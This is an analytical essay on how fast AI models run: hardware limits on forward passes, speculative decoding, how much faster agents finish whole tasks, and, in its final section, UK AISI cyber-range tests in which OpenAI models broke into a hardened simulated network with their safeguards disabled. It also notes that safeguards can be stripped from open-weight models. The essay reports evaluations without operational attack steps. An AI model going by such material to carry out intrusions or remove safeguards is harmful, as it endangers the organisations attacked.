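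Narayanan and Kapoor avoid detailed scenarios. When the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would be pretty much like 2025. But they do make two specific predictions about ability. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Calculation alone gives computers a decisive advantage in chess, but they think forecasting an election requires fairly little calculation, and that skilled people with simple tools already get nearly everything out of the available data.

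Most of the view is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the limits outside the technology, so they say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. Fast, widespread effects would count against it. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable of transforming a field. They accept that such agents would be a much tougher test of their claims about outside barriers.

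## How fast can a model think?

Yudkowsky and Soares get their ratio of ten million by comparing a chip, which runs about a billion clock cycles a second, with a neuron, which fires at most about 100 times a second. They use the ratio to make a point about physics, but others take it as a measure of how much faster AI thinks.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) objects that a chip does nothing useful in a single cycle. A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies large grids of parameters by numbers that represent the text so far. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. The quickest possible matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 cycles.

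A commenter on Erdil's post replied that the same is true of brains, since nobody completes a thought in one firing of a neuron. This seems right, so neither rate measures the speed of thought. For a language model, the time a whole forward pass takes is a more useful measure.

### Two estimates of a forward pass

Erdil counts about 100 layers in a typical large model, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other. A multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes at least 100 microseconds, so:

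200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

One token every 20 milliseconds is 50 tokens per second in a single chain of thought.

Two years earlier, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had arrived at a time almost 30 times shorter. He counted 160 multiplications in a row for Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, and expected each to take 4 to 5 microseconds on a large cluster of A100s:

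160 multiplications × 4.5 microseconds ≈ 0.7 milliseconds

That would be about 1,400 tokens per second.

Steinhardt and Erdil count a similar number of steps, so nearly all the difference is in the time per step. Steinhardt splits each multiplication among hundreds or thousands of chips, so each chip gets a small piece. Erdil requires each chip to be used efficiently. If a chip needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest job, that overhead takes up about 5 percent of a 100-microsecond job but most of a 5-microsecond one. Steinhardt's time per step is almost exactly Erdil's minimum. Steinhardt hoped that his chips could still work at 30 to 50 percent of their capacity, which looks optimistic given Erdil's timings. Both could still be right about speed, with Steinhardt's approach costing far more per token.

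Steinhardt also worked out how much speed an operator could buy by wasting more of each chip. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions: the two sides of the grid of parameters, and the number of requests that the chips handle together. Suppose the operator halves all three. Each chip then has an eighth of the work, but it works at half its normal rate, because it spends more of its time waiting for data. It finishes in a quarter of the time. In general, if utilisation (the share of the chip's capacity in use) falls by a factor of *k*, then:

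new time = old time × (1/*k*³) ÷ (1/*k*) = old time / *k*²

The cost per token rises only by a factor of *k*, so customers would get four times the speed for twice the price. If this scaling had no limit, ten times the price would buy 140,000 tokens per second.

Steinhardt knew that his rule had a limit. Delays in memory and between chips add 1 to 2 microseconds to every multiplication, however small the pieces are. At 1.5 microseconds each, the delays in 160 multiplications add 0.24 milliseconds per token, which limits speed to about 4,200 tokens per second. On those chips, his rule could at best triple his original speed.

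### Why adding chips stops helping

If customers could get four times the speed for twice the price, companies should be selling much faster models. Erdil takes up this puzzle in his 2025 paper for Epoch AI, and his answer is that the chips spend too long waiting for one another. When several chips share a multiplication, each ends up with only part of the result. They have to combine the parts before the next multiplication can start. His simplified model adds this wait to the time for fetching parameters from memory:

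time per token = (number of exchanges × time per exchange) + (fetching time for one chip ÷ number of chips)

Using more chips shortens the fetching but lengthens each exchange, because more chips take part. Erdil estimates that an exchange among *N* chips takes 2 microseconds × (√*N* − 1).

Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers with four exchanges each, or 320 exchanges per token. Its parameters fill 140 gigabytes, which a single H100 chip would need about 42 milliseconds to read. Erdil's formula then gives these results:

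| H100 chips | Fetching per token | Exchanges per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

The best number is 26. A customer with unlimited money who rented 100 chips would wait longer for each token.

Two rules of thumb follow from the model. First, speed falls roughly with the square root of an AI model's size, so one ten times larger runs about a third as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at best. Second, speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, so doubling the bandwidth cuts the time per token by only about 20 percent.

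Erdil's full model uses longer, more realistic delays. For five large language models on H100s, it gives top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens per second, even with speculative decoding.

These delays have little to do with the amount of data. Erdil points out in the shorter companion to his paper that, with one common method, eight H100s in the same machine need 30 microseconds to combine a single byte. A faster cable wouldn't shorten that delay. Epoch AI has since changed its method for comparing chips, which now accounts for memory and communication as well as arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

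### Keeping the model on the chip

Most AI chips keep the model's parameters in separate memory next to the processor and fetch them for every forward pass. Without speculative decoding, this sets a simple ceiling for one customer on one device:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 19 tokens per second when running a model compressed to 4 gigabytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters at the usual precision, even a device with the fastest separate memory produces only a few tens of tokens per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

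On-chip memory sits on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. It is far faster than memory on separate chips, but it takes up so much room that an ordinary chip can hold very little of it. Cerebras therefore makes each chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, which holds 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, on the Cerebras blog, that the company places a model's layers on several wafers and each token passes through them in turn.

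Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX uses many small chips instead. One rack holds 256 of them, each with half a gigabyte of memory. A model has to fit in this memory, which gets expensive. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, takes up 965 gigabytes, so it would need 22 Cerebras wafers or eight Groq racks.

The Groq design also reduces the waiting that Erdil describes. Peddie (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, gives the time to send data between two chips as:

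transfer time = A + N/B

The time it takes to send data between chips depends on a fixed delay before the first bit arrives, the amount of data, and the speed of the link. When the system works for one customer at a time, there is very little data to send, so the fixed delay makes up most of the wait. On an ordinary system, the chips coordinate each transfer as it comes up. Groq uses a program that schedules every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle on which each chip sends its data. A chip can also send the first part of a result while it is still calculating the rest.

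### Speeds in 2026

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in August 2026, runs on Cerebras hardware. At its top speed of 750 tokens per second, each token takes about 1.3 milliseconds. OpenAI put this at 14 times the standard speed, according to IT之家's *最高每秒生成750个词元* (2026), a Chinese news story about the launch, so the standard speed must be about 54 tokens per second. Er's comparison, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 was 11 times slower than Ultrafast's top speed, implies about 70 tokens per second for Fable 5. Ordinary customers of the best models were therefore still getting roughly the speed Erdil had calculated in 2024.

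Smaller models run much faster. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second from Gemma 4 31B on the Groq 3 LPX, with 100,000 tokens already in the model's context. Nvidia reports a median of 4,767 tokens per second on a set of coding tasks, and more than 5,500 on a fifth of them.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | about 54 | 19 ms |
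| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.29 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX, coding | 4,767 | 0.21 ms |

A fast service doesn't always need unusual chips. In October OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for its newer GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use separate memory. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that this mode runs at up to eight times the model's standard speed. If Astra's standard speed is also near 50 tokens per second, Ultrafast would reach up to about 400.

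Erdil's 2025 maximum speeds for H100s are therefore out of date as limits on what a customer can buy, but his reasoning has held up better. He noted that earlier Groq chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but were only two to three times as fast, which is close to the cube root of 24 (2.9). The fastest systems of 2026 still have to move data between chips, so their makers have worked on reducing the delays this causes as well as on memory.

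### Guessing several tokens at once

These speeds don't directly measure how long a forward pass takes, because a system may get several tokens from each pass. The usual way to do this is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

The check has to preserve the large model's probability for each token. Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.4. The system keeps that guess 80 percent of the time, so the token is proposed and kept with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the large model's probability. If the large model gives the token a higher probability than the small one does, the system always keeps it. When the system rejects a guess, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

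Erdil estimates the gain by assuming that each guess has the same chance α of passing. If the small model guesses γ tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per round is:

(1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

With an 80 percent chance and five guesses, a round yields about 3.4 tokens. Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1. Five small passes and one large pass then take 15 milliseconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds per token instead of 10. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 tokens per second to 71 and the cost per token by about an eighth.

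A service that produces 750 tokens per second this way might run its large model only about 220 times per second, with each pass taking about 4.5 milliseconds. That would be more than six times Steinhardt's estimate of 0.7 milliseconds, even though 750 tokens per second is more than half of his 1,400.

Customers have no reason to care about this, since they get the same reasoning sooner. But the speedup depends on the text. Erdil found that 70 to 90 percent of guesses passed for various pairs of Llama models, which means 2.8 to 4.1 tokens per round of five guesses. A small model can easily guess the end of a stock phrase or a routine line of code. It is probably worse at guessing a surprising step in a new argument, so a speed measured on routine text may overstate how fast the system works through hard problems.

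### From tokens to thoughts

An average reader takes about 250 milliseconds per word. *Etalon* (2024), a method for testing how well systems serve language models, converts a similar reading speed to roughly 6 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol generates text about nine times as fast as that in its standard service, and about 125 times as fast on Cerebras hardware.

How much faster a model thinks than a person depends on the task, so the model does not think 125 times as fast in general. A chess player may see a good move within a second, without putting anything into words, while a model that writes out its analysis might need 5,000 tokens to find the same move. That would take the model about a minute and a half at 54 tokens per second and nearly 7 seconds at 750, so the player would be faster in both cases. The model would be much faster at summarising a 200-page contract. A model's thinking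 time is the number of tokens it uses divided by its serial speed, so training it to reach the same answer in half the tokens helps as much as doubling the speed of the hardware.

Erdil also argued, in replies to his post, that a computer's speed advantage over people shrinks as the work demands more. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but a 2024 model wrote perhaps 20 words per second, compared with about one for a person typing. He added that in 1997 an ordinary computer could play chess as well as the best humans only if it had far more time to think than they did.

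Another commenter suggested timing people and models on the hardest tasks that both can do. The commenter thought the language models of the day were already 10 to 100 times faster than people by that standard. This is probably the fairest comparison, though its result changes whenever models learn to do something harder.

### Counting total computation instead

Erdil prefers to compare how many calculations brains and machines do. He takes a common estimate that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, about as many as one H100. (Hotz's estimate was 20 times higher.) A forward pass of a leading model in 2024 took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² calculations. With as many calculations per second as a brain, such a model could therefore run at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, far above the 50 that customers were getting. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which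 the models of the time thought faster than people.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that the figure for a chip is the number of sums per second its owner can use, while the figure for the brain describes internal activity, which a person can't use to do 10¹⁵ sums in their head. A computer might also produce the same thoughts with much less calculation than the brain uses, so the comparison would overstate how fast people think.

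A second difficulty is that total computation measures throughput. Judging whether an AI could outthink a person in the next ten seconds requires knowing its serial speed, which is how fast it completes steps that must be done one after another.

Erdil replied that speed means little without quality, since a program that produces random tokens can be extremely fast. GPT-4 took longer over each token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a difficult task because it was more likely to solve it. This is a good reason to consider the amount of computation behind each token, but not to use computation alone, because the same model reaches the same answer sooner at 750 tokens per second than at 54.

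One commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, thought that special hardware could eventually run a brain-like system a million times faster than a brain. The hardware would have a separate multiplying circuit for every parameter. He calculated that a model with 175 billion parameters would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil answered that even at the speed of light, signals would take too long to cross so large a machine. If a signal has to cross a kilometre in each clock cycle, the clock can't tick more than 300,000 times per second. The engineer then proposed many small chips with optical links, but said there was no point in building this yet because the models of that time would go wrong within minutes.

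### How much further speed can rise

The speed of light sets only a loose limit on how fast a model can run on smaller machines. Light crosses ten metres in about 33 nanoseconds, so 200 crossings, one for each multiplication in Erdil's typical model, take less than 7 microseconds. That would allow about 150,000 forward passes per second if everything else took no time.

Engineers expect to hit limits well before that. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, calculated the limits for existing and planned hardware. With 128 chips and the standard memory of 2025, Llama 3.1 405B can produce at most about 750 tokens per second. Better memory would allow 1,500 to 2,800 on long texts. Reaching 10,000 or more would require smaller models, shorter texts, or new methods that let a model produce more of its text in parallel.

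Exchanges between chips are again a large part of the reason. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when many chips take part. In an 80-layer model, the exchanges take 0.36 milliseconds per token, so the model would generate fewer than 2,800 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory. If each exchange took 0.2 microseconds, the limit would be above 20,000.

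In his talk *Serving Intelligence*, Sankaralingam, one of the same researchers, is more hopeful. He says that established technology can easily reach 5,000 tokens per second for a model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and that 50,000 to 100,000 would need new algorithms and more flexible hardware. For DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, he estimates about 2,400, compared with about 660 in the study. Erdil's figure for the same model was 215, but he assumed older chips and longer delays. Calculated limits that differ by a factor of ten shouldn't inspire much confidence, and the assumptions about delay matter at least as much as the formulas.

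Cost may limit speed sooner. Davies and colleagues found that slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 tokens per second to 1,913 let the system produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same power. Few customers will pay so much more for the last 7 percent of speed.

To settle how far serial speed can rise, operators would have to publish how many forward passes per second their most capable model runs for one customer with a long text and no speculative decoding, and how many tokens each pass yields when speculative decoding is on. Together, these numbers would show whether gains come from faster hardware or better guessing. The gains from guessing soon level off. If 80 percent of guesses are accepted, even an endless string of them yields only five tokens per pass on average.

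Another measure worth tracking is how long 64 to 128 chips take to combine a result. Davies and colleagues think this time has to fall to about 1 microsecond before faster memory can have its full effect. If it stays well above that, the best models will probably level off at one or two thousand tokens per second. A top model that ran at 10,000 tokens per second with no loss of quality would show that someone had found one of the new methods.

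Developers may also use the gains to run larger models. Under Erdil's square-root rule, hardware that triples the speed of today's model could instead run a model nine times larger at today's speed. The measurement therefore has to track the most capable model at the time, because a small model's speed record is weak evidence of how fast the best models can think.

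## How much does faster thinking speed up whole tasks?

A faster model shortens only its own part of a job, just as a faster designer saves little time on a bridge. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the size of the gain. If the model accounts for a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

speedup of the whole task = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

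Suppose an agent takes 100 minutes to repair a program, with the model spending 80 minutes reading and writing code and the tests taking 20. A model ten times as fast would finish its part in 8 minutes, cutting the total to 28 minutes and making the repair about 3.6 times as fast. Even an instant model would leave 20 minutes of tests, so speeding up the model alone can make the repair at most five times as fast. In general, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the model's share of the original time.

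### Office work at up to 14 times the speed

Anyone who knows how much faster a whole job became can use the law in reverse to estimate *f*. In July 2026 Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office work, both at standard speed and in Ultrafast mode, which is up to 14 times as fast. It used the same agent program, Codex, and the same medium level of reasoning each time. Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality. So:

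1/5.6 = (1 − *f*) + *f*/14, which gives *f* ≈ 0.885

ceiling = 1/(1 − 0.885) ≈ 8.7

Of every 100 minutes on the standard service, the model took about 88.5 and everything else took 11.5. Ultrafast cut the model's time to 6.3 minutes but did not change the other 11.5. Doubling the token speed from there would save only about three more minutes.

But 14 is the peak gain in token speed, and the average over the whole benchmark was probably lower. A smaller gain would mean that the model took up more of the original time, which raises the ceiling. If the average was 10, *f* is about 0.91 and the ceiling is about 11.5. If it was 7, the ceiling is 24. The test suggests that an instant model would do this kind of work at least 8.7 times as fast, but it doesn't show how much faster. Cerebras ran the test itself and sells chips, so it has an interest in a high result.

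The company's other result doesn't allow this calculation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. These are different models in different agent programs, so they may write different numbers of tokens per question. By Er's comparison, Ultrafast produces tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1.6 times as many tokens, it would finish in about a seventh of the time even if neither model spent any time waiting for anything else.

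### Where agents' time goes

Researchers can also measure *f* directly, by timing what an agent does. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their everyday work. The logs record when each event happened, so the researchers could separate the model's own time from its time waiting for tools. Between a user's request and the final answer, tools took 60 percent of the time and the model 41 percent, with a small overlap. An instant model would have made this work only about 1.7 times as fast.

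But requests varied widely. Half of them took 38 seconds or less, and the median time spent in tools was 0.3 seconds, so nearly all the wait in a typical request was for the model. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. A faster model would therefore make most requests much quicker but do little for the few that take longest.

Token generation is also only part of the model's time. In a typical Codex step, the first token took about 3.1 seconds to arrive, and the model needed another 3 seconds to write 184 tokens. If the model wrote 14 times as fast but the wait for the first token stayed the same, the step would take 3.3 seconds instead of 6.1, which is less than twice as fast. Requests may also have to queue. *JS$^2$* (2026) reports that queueing overtakes token generation as the main delay when many requests arrive at once.

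Two other studies of agents that run code give similar results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had a fixed amount of real time for each task, and tools took 54 to 73 percent of it, depending on the model. Qwen-35B, a small model that generated 127 tokens per second, spent 70 percent of its time waiting for tools. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured agents on 144 tasks. The model took 40 to 45 percent of the total time, starting the agent and its isolated workspace took 31 to 48 percent, and tools took the rest, mostly to run tests.

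Several measurements put the model's share of the time much higher. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) gives 71 to 98 percent across its benchmarks. In *JS$^2$* the share is 60 to 72 percent when agents search the web, and 99.87 percent when they write short programs that take almost no time to run. *SPORK* (2026) claims that tool delays dominate, but it reports that they take only 16, 19 and 37 percent of the time on three benchmarks. *DynAMO* (2026) attributes 91 percent to the model and the software that coordinates its agents, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the tool delays themselves, at 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call.

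Amdahl's law turns some of these shares into speedups, on the generous assumption that all of the model's time shrinks equally:

| Work | Model's share of the time | Speedup with a model 14 times as fast | Speedup with an instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 99.87% | 13.8 | about 770 |
| Searching the web | 60–72% | 2.3–3.0 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Developers' everyday requests | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
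| Programming, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Running code against the clock | 27–46% | 1.3–1.7 | 1.4–1.9 |

The results differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. A benchmark exercise may run in a fraction of a second, while a real project can take many minutes to compile and test. Web search times also vary. On one benchmark in *SPORK*, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. The everyday logs are probably the best guide to what a working programmer would gain, and they support the view that delays will last.

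Even those figures leave out the time between requests. When Zhu and colleagues included that time, with no gap longer than an hour, people's reading, thinking and absences took up 64 percent of a session.

### Finding out why a system failed

Investigating a failure is closer to the office work in GDP-Val, since most of it is reading and reasoning. OpenAI's *How Ultrafast cut incident investigation from hours to minutes at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company's engineers now use Ultrafast by default when something breaks. They can look into several possible causes at once and get answers before their attention moves elsewhere. When OpenAI announced the mode in August, it said the model reads logs, gathers what engineers have written to one another, suggests what to check next and helps prepare a fix. Speed is especially useful here because the evidence keeps changing while the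 system is down.

The engineers still choose and deploy the fix, so "hours to minutes" describes the investigation, not the whole outage. If finding the cause takes two hours of a three-hour outage, cutting that to six minutes makes the investigation 20 times as fast. The outage still lasts 66 minutes, so recovery is only 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI reports that engineers at the Japanese company Rakuten cut their average time for the whole recovery by about half with the help of Codex, though this was not a test of Ultrafast.

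A quick answer also helps little if it is wrong. Alex Palcuie, an engineer who helps keep Anthropic's services running, told a software conference that Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations (*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, 2026). If a model blames the wrong component after ten seconds, its users can lose an hour.

Fixing a problem may take longer than diagnosing it. In November, OpenAI engineers described the company's system of agents for finding out why ChatGPT has slowed down, and they called fixing the problem "the hard part". The system also tries to find faults in each diagnosis, which is one way to use extra speed to get a more accurate answer.

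### Work that waits for the physical world

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications. In one that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop took more than 70 percent of the time. In another, Pi-AutoR, running experiments took 90 percent, so an instant model would make the whole task only 1.1 times as fast.

Those experiments ran on computers, and many others are slower. Builders usually judge a concrete mix by its strength after 28 days. A researcher looking for a stronger mix might need a day to study each result before choosing the next mix. Twelve trials, one after another, would take 348 days. An AI that studied each result in a second would still need 336 days, because each test would still take 28 days.

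Training a new AI model can involve the same kind of wait. If a laboratory spends two days planning a training run, three weeks carrying it out and a day studying the result, instant thinking would cut the total from 24 days to 21. Machines also have speed limits. A robot arm that already moves as fast as is safe near people won't move any faster if its controller decides sooner.

OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast, which generates tokens faster, to let them run several batches in a working day. This should work if the model's own reading and writing took up most of the night, but not if the experiments themselves take eight hours.

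### Changing the job

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but an AI with plenty of time to think can look for a different way to do it. The researcher testing concrete could pour 50 mixes on the same day. Strength after seven days is a fair guide to strength after 28, so the researcher could run three rounds of 50 mixes, judge each round after a week, and then give the best mix a full 28-day test. This would take 49 days and cover 150 mixes, while testing 12 mixes one at a time takes 336 days, almost seven times as long. A good simulation could rule out poor mixes before anyone poured them.

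Somebody still has to pour and crush 150 samples, and the researcher can't rely on the simulation unless earlier measurements have made it accurate. If the builders insist on the final 28-day test, the researcher has to wait for that too.

In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson argued that people who get more computing power often take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If 100 agents work for an hour, spending 6 minutes on steps that must happen in order and 54 minutes on work they can share, a single agent would need about 90 hours to do as much. But if a job would take one agent only an hour, including the same 6 minutes of ordered steps, 100 agents could finish it at most 9.2 times as fast.

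A single task often contains little work that can run in parallel. According to *SPORK*, only 15 to 25 percent of tool calls on two benchmarks could run alongside the preceding call. On GAIA, one of the two, tools took 19 percent of the time. Even if a quarter of the calls there overlapped completely with the preceding ones, an agent would save only about 5 percent of its total time, assuming those calls were of average length. Agents can also reason in parallel, which is how *DynAMO* reduced its delays.

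Engineers can rewrite slow tools too. According to tokenfeed, an AI news site, when one of OpenAI's coding models reached nearly 1,000 tokens per second, the software that connected customers to it became the slow part. An agent fixing a bug might send dozens of requests, and each one needed a new connection. OpenAI had already shortened the wait for the first token by reusing stored data and removing steps in its network, and it then began to keep the connection open. Programmers could reduce other delays too, for example by keeping workspaces ready so that agents don't wait for them to start, or by running only the tests that a change could affect. Agents can write much of this software themselves.

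Changing the job works best for software and for broad searches, in which trying fifty options takes little longer than trying one. Amdahl's law better describes a single job whose steps have a fixed order and length, such as one large training run or a legally required safety test. AI research includes both kinds of work. Agents can write code and analyse results faster, but their experiments share the same chips, so doubling the number of agents won't double the number of experiments unless some chips are idle.

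Better records would show how far *f* can change. An operator could run the same model on the same jobs at two speeds and publish separate times for generating tokens, waiting for the first token, queueing, running tools and waiting for people. The operator would also have to count the agent's steps, because a faster agent may use the time it saves to run more tests.

Repeating the measurement a year later would be even more informative. The minutes per finished job that don't depend on the model will stay about the same if the delays are as hard to reduce as the sceptics think, but will fall if agents and engineers can redesign the work. Zhu and colleagues have released their data and the software that collected it, so other groups could start with programming. Laboratories would need to record how many weeks and experiments it takes to get from an idea to a confirmed result.

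## What AI has broken into so far

So far, AI systems have done their most skilful hacking in simulations, and have mostly entered real organisations by simple means. The evidence ranges from puzzles that researchers write as tests to attacks on real organisations, and most of it dates from 2026. Making a model faster shortens each break-in attempt, but doesn't show which computers the model can get into.

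### A weakly defended network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests how well leading models can hack. Its simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player must exploit a flaw to reach hidden text. AISI reports that no model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

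Each puzzle tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network may have to complete dozens of steps in a row. If a model got each step right 95 percent of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes, it would complete a 32-step attack about 19 percent of the time. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan a whole attack and try something else when a step fails.

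The Last Ones is a range with 32 steps, from a first look at a small company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

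The company in The Last Ones had weak defences, and AISI had deliberately planted mistakes that opened a route through them. The result is therefore little evidence for or against the sceptics' argument that careful owners can find and remove their mistakes.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. This time AISI did not plant a way in. It wanted to know whether models could find their own way through a network whose designers had identified the likely threats and asked experts to review the plans (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

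*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that the security company SpecterOps helped to build. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped to review its design. The network had separate sections for office work, administration and research. Its defences included protective software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a special computer for the most sensitive administrative work. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section, and gave it no logins or hints.

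AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three models it tested came from OpenAI:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

An equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the task, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

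Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the newest model can solve this range reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding all twelve times. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against other networks.

The way the models worked surprised AISI more than the score did. Both Astra models carried out what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had never seen in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This ability matters for the argument about scarce experts, because a model that can only repeat known techniques will get stuck once a company has defended against all of them.

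One way for a model to reach "Critical", OpenAI's top level of hacking ability, is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI's results support the "Critical" rating for the Astra models.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some news stories' comparison of the five months it took to build the range with the five hours it took to break it, because building a test is a different task from passing it. A fair comparison would need the time human experts take to break into the same network. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero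 Energy is than The Last Ones.

At $168, an attack could be profitable against almost any company, regardless of how the AI compares with people. But that figure covers only the model. A criminal would also have to choose targets, set up the agent and turn the access into money.

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Some of the twelve runs must have overlapped, given their median time. An attacker could likewise run many copies at once against different companies.

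### What the test left out

Some of the test conditions AISI describes made the models' task easier than a real attack would be, while others may have held the models back.

| Condition | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Whether an attacker could get the same work out of the public versions |
| Protective software ran, but no security team watched or responded | Whether a model could go unnoticed, or finish before someone shut it out |
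| A set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems | Whether they could have got in from outside |
| The models had no internet access | Whether they would do better if they could look things up and fetch tools |
| The network had no cloud systems or real users | Whether they could cope with an ordinary company, which has more weak points but also more to search through |
| One of Windows' protections was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Whether a fully protected and updated network would have held |
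| The goal was to obtain one administrator's login secret | Whether they could steal data, cause damage or keep their access |

The safeguards are the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened them before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has approved. So the test doesn't show that a member of the public could get the model to break into a company.

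This protection may not last long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that such models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

The set-up mistake damages the result more. AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break in through the computers at its edge, but they could reach internal systems from the start. Although they still had no logins, AISI accepts that they in effect began with a foothold. Attackers do get footholds in real companies, for example by tricking an employee, so the range still tested a realistic part of an attack, though not the whole of one.

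Zero Energy has no cloud systems or users, which could make it either easier or harder to attack than a real company. Most companies now rely on outside services to store files and check who is logging in, so a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual. A real company would also have forgotten old machines and staff who reuse passwords. An attacker would probably find an ordinary company easier to enter than Zero Energy but more confusing to search.

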